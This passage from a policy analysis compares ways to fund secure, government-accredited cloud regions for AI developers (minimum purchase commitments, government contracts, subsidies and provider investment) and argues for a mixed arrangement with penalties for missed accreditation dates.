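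| Government purchase commitment | Taxpayers, for the government's share | Taxpayers, up to the amount promised |
| Government subsidy | Taxpayers | The government if it owns the site, otherwise mostly the provider |
| Provider investment | The provider at first, then its customers through higher prices | The provider |

Hourly fees alone probably could not support a new site, because a few departures could empty it. Suppose a provider built six halls and only four developers came. The two empty halls would lose about $570 million a year, even if they held no chips. To recover that, the provider would have to charge each of the four developers about $140 million more a year, which might deter a fifth developer from joining and cause one of the four to leave.

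Minimum purchases solve that problem for the provider by moving the risk to developers. AWS already does something similar on a smaller scale in its Secret region, where it offers discounts of up to 79 percent to customers who commit to a steady amount of computing for one or three years (AWS 2025). The largest discount may not apply to GPU machines, but the offer suggests how far a provider will cut prices in return for guaranteed purchases. A large developer could accept such a commitment more easily than a small one, whose lenders might worry about a bill it cannot cancel.

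Government purchases have paid for classified regions before. The CIA's 2013 contract with AWS covered both the first Top Secret region and the Secret region that opened in 2017, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017). Australia is now funding classified cloud capacity in much the same way. Government purchasing suits a new accredited region because accreditation requires a government customer anyway. But an agency that pays for capacity will expect to use it first, and few agencies need 100,000 accelerators. A commitment the size of Australia's would cover about a quarter of *F* and none of the chips.

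A subsidy has a stronger economic justification, since a theft would harm the country as well as the developer. If the government paid only for the security that developers share, it could spend much less than the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* envisages. In the three-developer example, shared security would cost $500 million a year, compared with $5.1 billion for the developers' ordinary computing. But the subsidy would cover only about a quarter of each developer's extra cost, because developers would still bear the costs of slower research, delay and separate halls. It would also use public money to help some of the world's most valuable companies, which might then ask for more protection than they would buy themselves.

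The provider can pay for construction itself, as AWS is doing for its expansion. It can then build without waiting for a budget from Congress, and rent spare capacity to agencies. But it will build only what it expects to sell, and may design the site for the agencies it already serves. It may also withdraw, as Microsoft did in Australia, if it decides the terms are not worth the risk.

A mixed arrangement would make more sense than any of these alone. Developers know best how much computing they will need, so they should commit to paying for their own halls and chips. The provider could take the risk on any empty space it builds. The government could pay for some of the shared security and, more importantly, compensate developers if it misses an agreed accreditation date. Once chips are installed, a six-month delay would cost three developers about $2.4 billion in total, or nearly five years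 of *F*. Meeting the deadline could therefore be worth more to developers than a subsidy, and would cost taxpayers far less.
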